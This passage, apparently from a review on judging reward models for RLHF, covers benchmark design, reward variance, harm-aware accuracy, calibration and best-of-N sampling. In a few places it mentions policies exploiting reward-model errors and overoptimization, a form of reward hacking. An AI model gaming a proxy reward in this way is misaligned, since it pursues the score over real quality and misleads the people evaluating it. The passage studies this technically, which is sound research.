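The table gives the share of the variation in γ that some of the designs explained, for one of the two policies tested.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution, as in RewardBench | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 3% |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
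| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 21% |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 41% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

RewardBench's maths design does badly partly because its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so length helps to identify the right answer. Using answers from several models worked much better than RM-Bench's method of restyling one answer. A benchmark with varied mistakes probably has a better chance of including those a policy will exploit.

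The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because γ came from best-of-N sampling on the same set of maths problems that supplied the benchmark items. A close match to γ also didn't carry over fully to training. One design accounted for about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another accounted for more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark to match γ alone. With 14 reward models, the gap between 74% and 83% could easily be chance, but the advice is still sensible because γ describes only one way of using a reward model.

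### Too little separation between scores

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher. In policy-gradient training, the policy learns from how far each answer's score is above or below the average. If all the policy's answers get nearly the same score, it has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the separation by *reward variance*:

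$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is computed over the answers a policy generates, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

Suppose a policy writes four answers with equal probability, of true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1. Reward model C scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which puts all six pairs in the right order. Reward model D scores them 0.9, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, which ranks the best answer first but reverses the other three, so only three pairs are right. Both models' scores span the full range from −1 to 1, but C's scores outside 0.50 to 0.53 go to answers this policy almost never writes, so rescaling C's scores within that range wouldn't spread these four further apart.

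The reward variance is 0.000125 for C and 0.32 for D. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, training changes each number at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. For the best answer, that rate is 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, with C and 0.25 × 0.975, or about 0.24, with D. Average true quality initially rises 35 times as fast with D, even though D's accuracy is no better than guessing.

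Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes the training objective nearly flat. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. These results don't apply to best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfect ranking is always best.

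To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and existing answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For a sixth, they compressed ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, along with ArmoRM.

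| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on ready-made answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on ready-made answers only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training with the squeezed model raised true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than ArmoRM's own scores did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on ready-made answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

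Six reward models is a very small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to including one that was perfectly accurate but deliberately uninformative. The evidence on ready-made answers is more relevant to benchmarks. A benchmark built from such answers would score the model trained only on ready-made answers higher, at 76.2, than the one trained on the policy's answers, at 63.0. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

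The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. True reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when training used an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. A developer who stops after a short run may therefore prefer a different reward model than a developer who trains for much longer.

In another experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but true reward didn't rise to match. Differences in variance may also help explain the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found, though they didn't measure variance.

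### Errors that harm, errors that don't, and errors that help

Accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the source of the 156 RLOO runs, sorts a reward model's errors by what they do to training instead:

- **Harmful errors** include a high score for a bad answer, which the policy may learn to produce. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because it can hold up progress towards better ones.
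- **Benign errors** hardly affect training. The wrong score may be below the average for the policy's answers, so that the policy moves away from the answer anyway, or the answer may be one that the policy almost never writes.
- **Beneficial errors** speed up learning. The main example is a low score for a mediocre answer.

Some errors are beneficial because a mediocre answer can take probability that would otherwise go to the best one. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and 79 bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.62. In the same simple policy, training pushes up the best answer at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer grows so much faster that the best answer's probability falls. Once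 the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer hardly ever appears, so learning almost stops.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average is −0.98. The push on the best answer is then 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.020, and the push on the mediocre answer is slightly negative, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. In a real language model, raising the probability of a mediocre answer may also make a similar, better one more likely.

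A related problem appeared when the team trained Qwen3-1.7B to obey two constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both faster when it earned a point only for meeting both. When the constraints started out about equally easy, both scoring methods tended to work.

These ideas lead to a modified score, *harm-aware accuracy*. For a set S of items, each with a right answer y⁺ and wrong answers y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on, it is

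$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\}\Big]$$

V̄(x) is the reward model's average score for the policy's own answers to the prompt, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the right answer scores 0.2 and the only wrong one scores 0.4, that is an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it isn't an error if the policy's answers average 0.6, because training would discourage the wrong answer anyway, but it is if they average 0.3.

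This measure can understate the harm of an error. In the example with an average of 0.6, training also discourages the right answer, which is harmless if that answer is mediocre but very harmful if it is the best one available. The measure also requires sampling from the policy, so a leaderboard can't publish one figure that holds for every developer.

In the 156 runs, which again used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true reward, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by plain accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

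### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities its scores imply match how often it is right. If it gives its top-scored answers a 70% chance of being best, about 70% of them should be. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reward models on RewardBench 2, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores of each item's four answers into probabilities. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instruction following. The paper leaves open whether better calibration leads to better policies.

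It could matter in policy-gradient training, where the size of the gaps affects what the policy learns. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so what matters there is whether the very highest-scoring answers are in fact good. Gui and colleagues express this with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

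$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

In best-of-N sampling, every part of the ranking counts equally when N = 1. When N = 64, nearly half of the weight falls on the top 1% of answers, which have little effect on ordinary accuracy. Gui and colleagues therefore compare the average quality of the top-scoring answers with that of all answers. If the difference is negative, the top-scoring answers are worse on average than answers chosen at random.

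They applied this test to 13 reward models on PPE's five correctness tests, using the top four of each prompt's 32 answers. The difference was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and test, all of them on the coding test. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at N = 32. With InternLM2-7B, the share fell from the start and dropped by 17.1 points.

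The new test was hardly better than accuracy at finding these cases. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether a developer should limit N and the other half to check whether the limit helped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new test scored 0.983 and accuracy 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. But they measured accuracy on the same task and the same policies' answers, advantages that a general benchmark lacks. The new test can also help a developer choose the limit on N.

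Researchers can also check calibration while a policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded whether each of 25,600 answers in a training run was correct. The probabilities from its calibrated reward were about twice as close to the truth as those from an ordinary model judge, and the gap between reward and truth didn't widen as the policy changed. But the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. For some groups of sampled answers, neither reward gave the policy much signal.

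### Inferring judgment from a trained policy

A poor policy doesn't prove that its reward model is inaccurate. The reward model may rank answers well but score this policy's answers too close together, or the developer may have trained for too long or with unsuitable settings. The three Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested are a likely example. They did best at picking among the starting policy's answers but helped little in PPO, probably because the gaps between their scores were small or because new kinds of answers appeared during training.

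A good policy doesn't prove that its reward model has good judgment either. The reward model's errors may involve answers that the policy never produces, or they may even improve the policy. On PPE's coding test, the programs that InternLM2-7B scored highest were worse than randomly chosen ones, but Frick and colleagues used it to train a policy that Chatbot Arena voters clearly preferred to the starting model. Perhaps its errors on code had little effect on most of the voters' conversations.

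A single policy can be weak evidence of how well its reward model judges. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher initially gives a reward model a 50% chance of judging well. A reward model that judges well produces a good policy 70% of the time, and one that judges badly does so 40% of the time. A good policy then raises the probability that the reward model judges well to only 64%, and a bad policy lowers it to 33%. Training more policies from different families would help, because a problem peculiar to one policy is unlikely to recur in all of them.

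Grading the policy's own answers during training would help more. If the reward model starts ranking these answers badly, its judgment has failed on the kind of text that matters for this policy, whatever its benchmark score. The spurious correctness that Lai and colleagues describe is one way this can happen. If the reward model still ranks the answers well but the policy has stopped improving, the researcher should check the reward variance and training settings before blaming the reward model's judgment.
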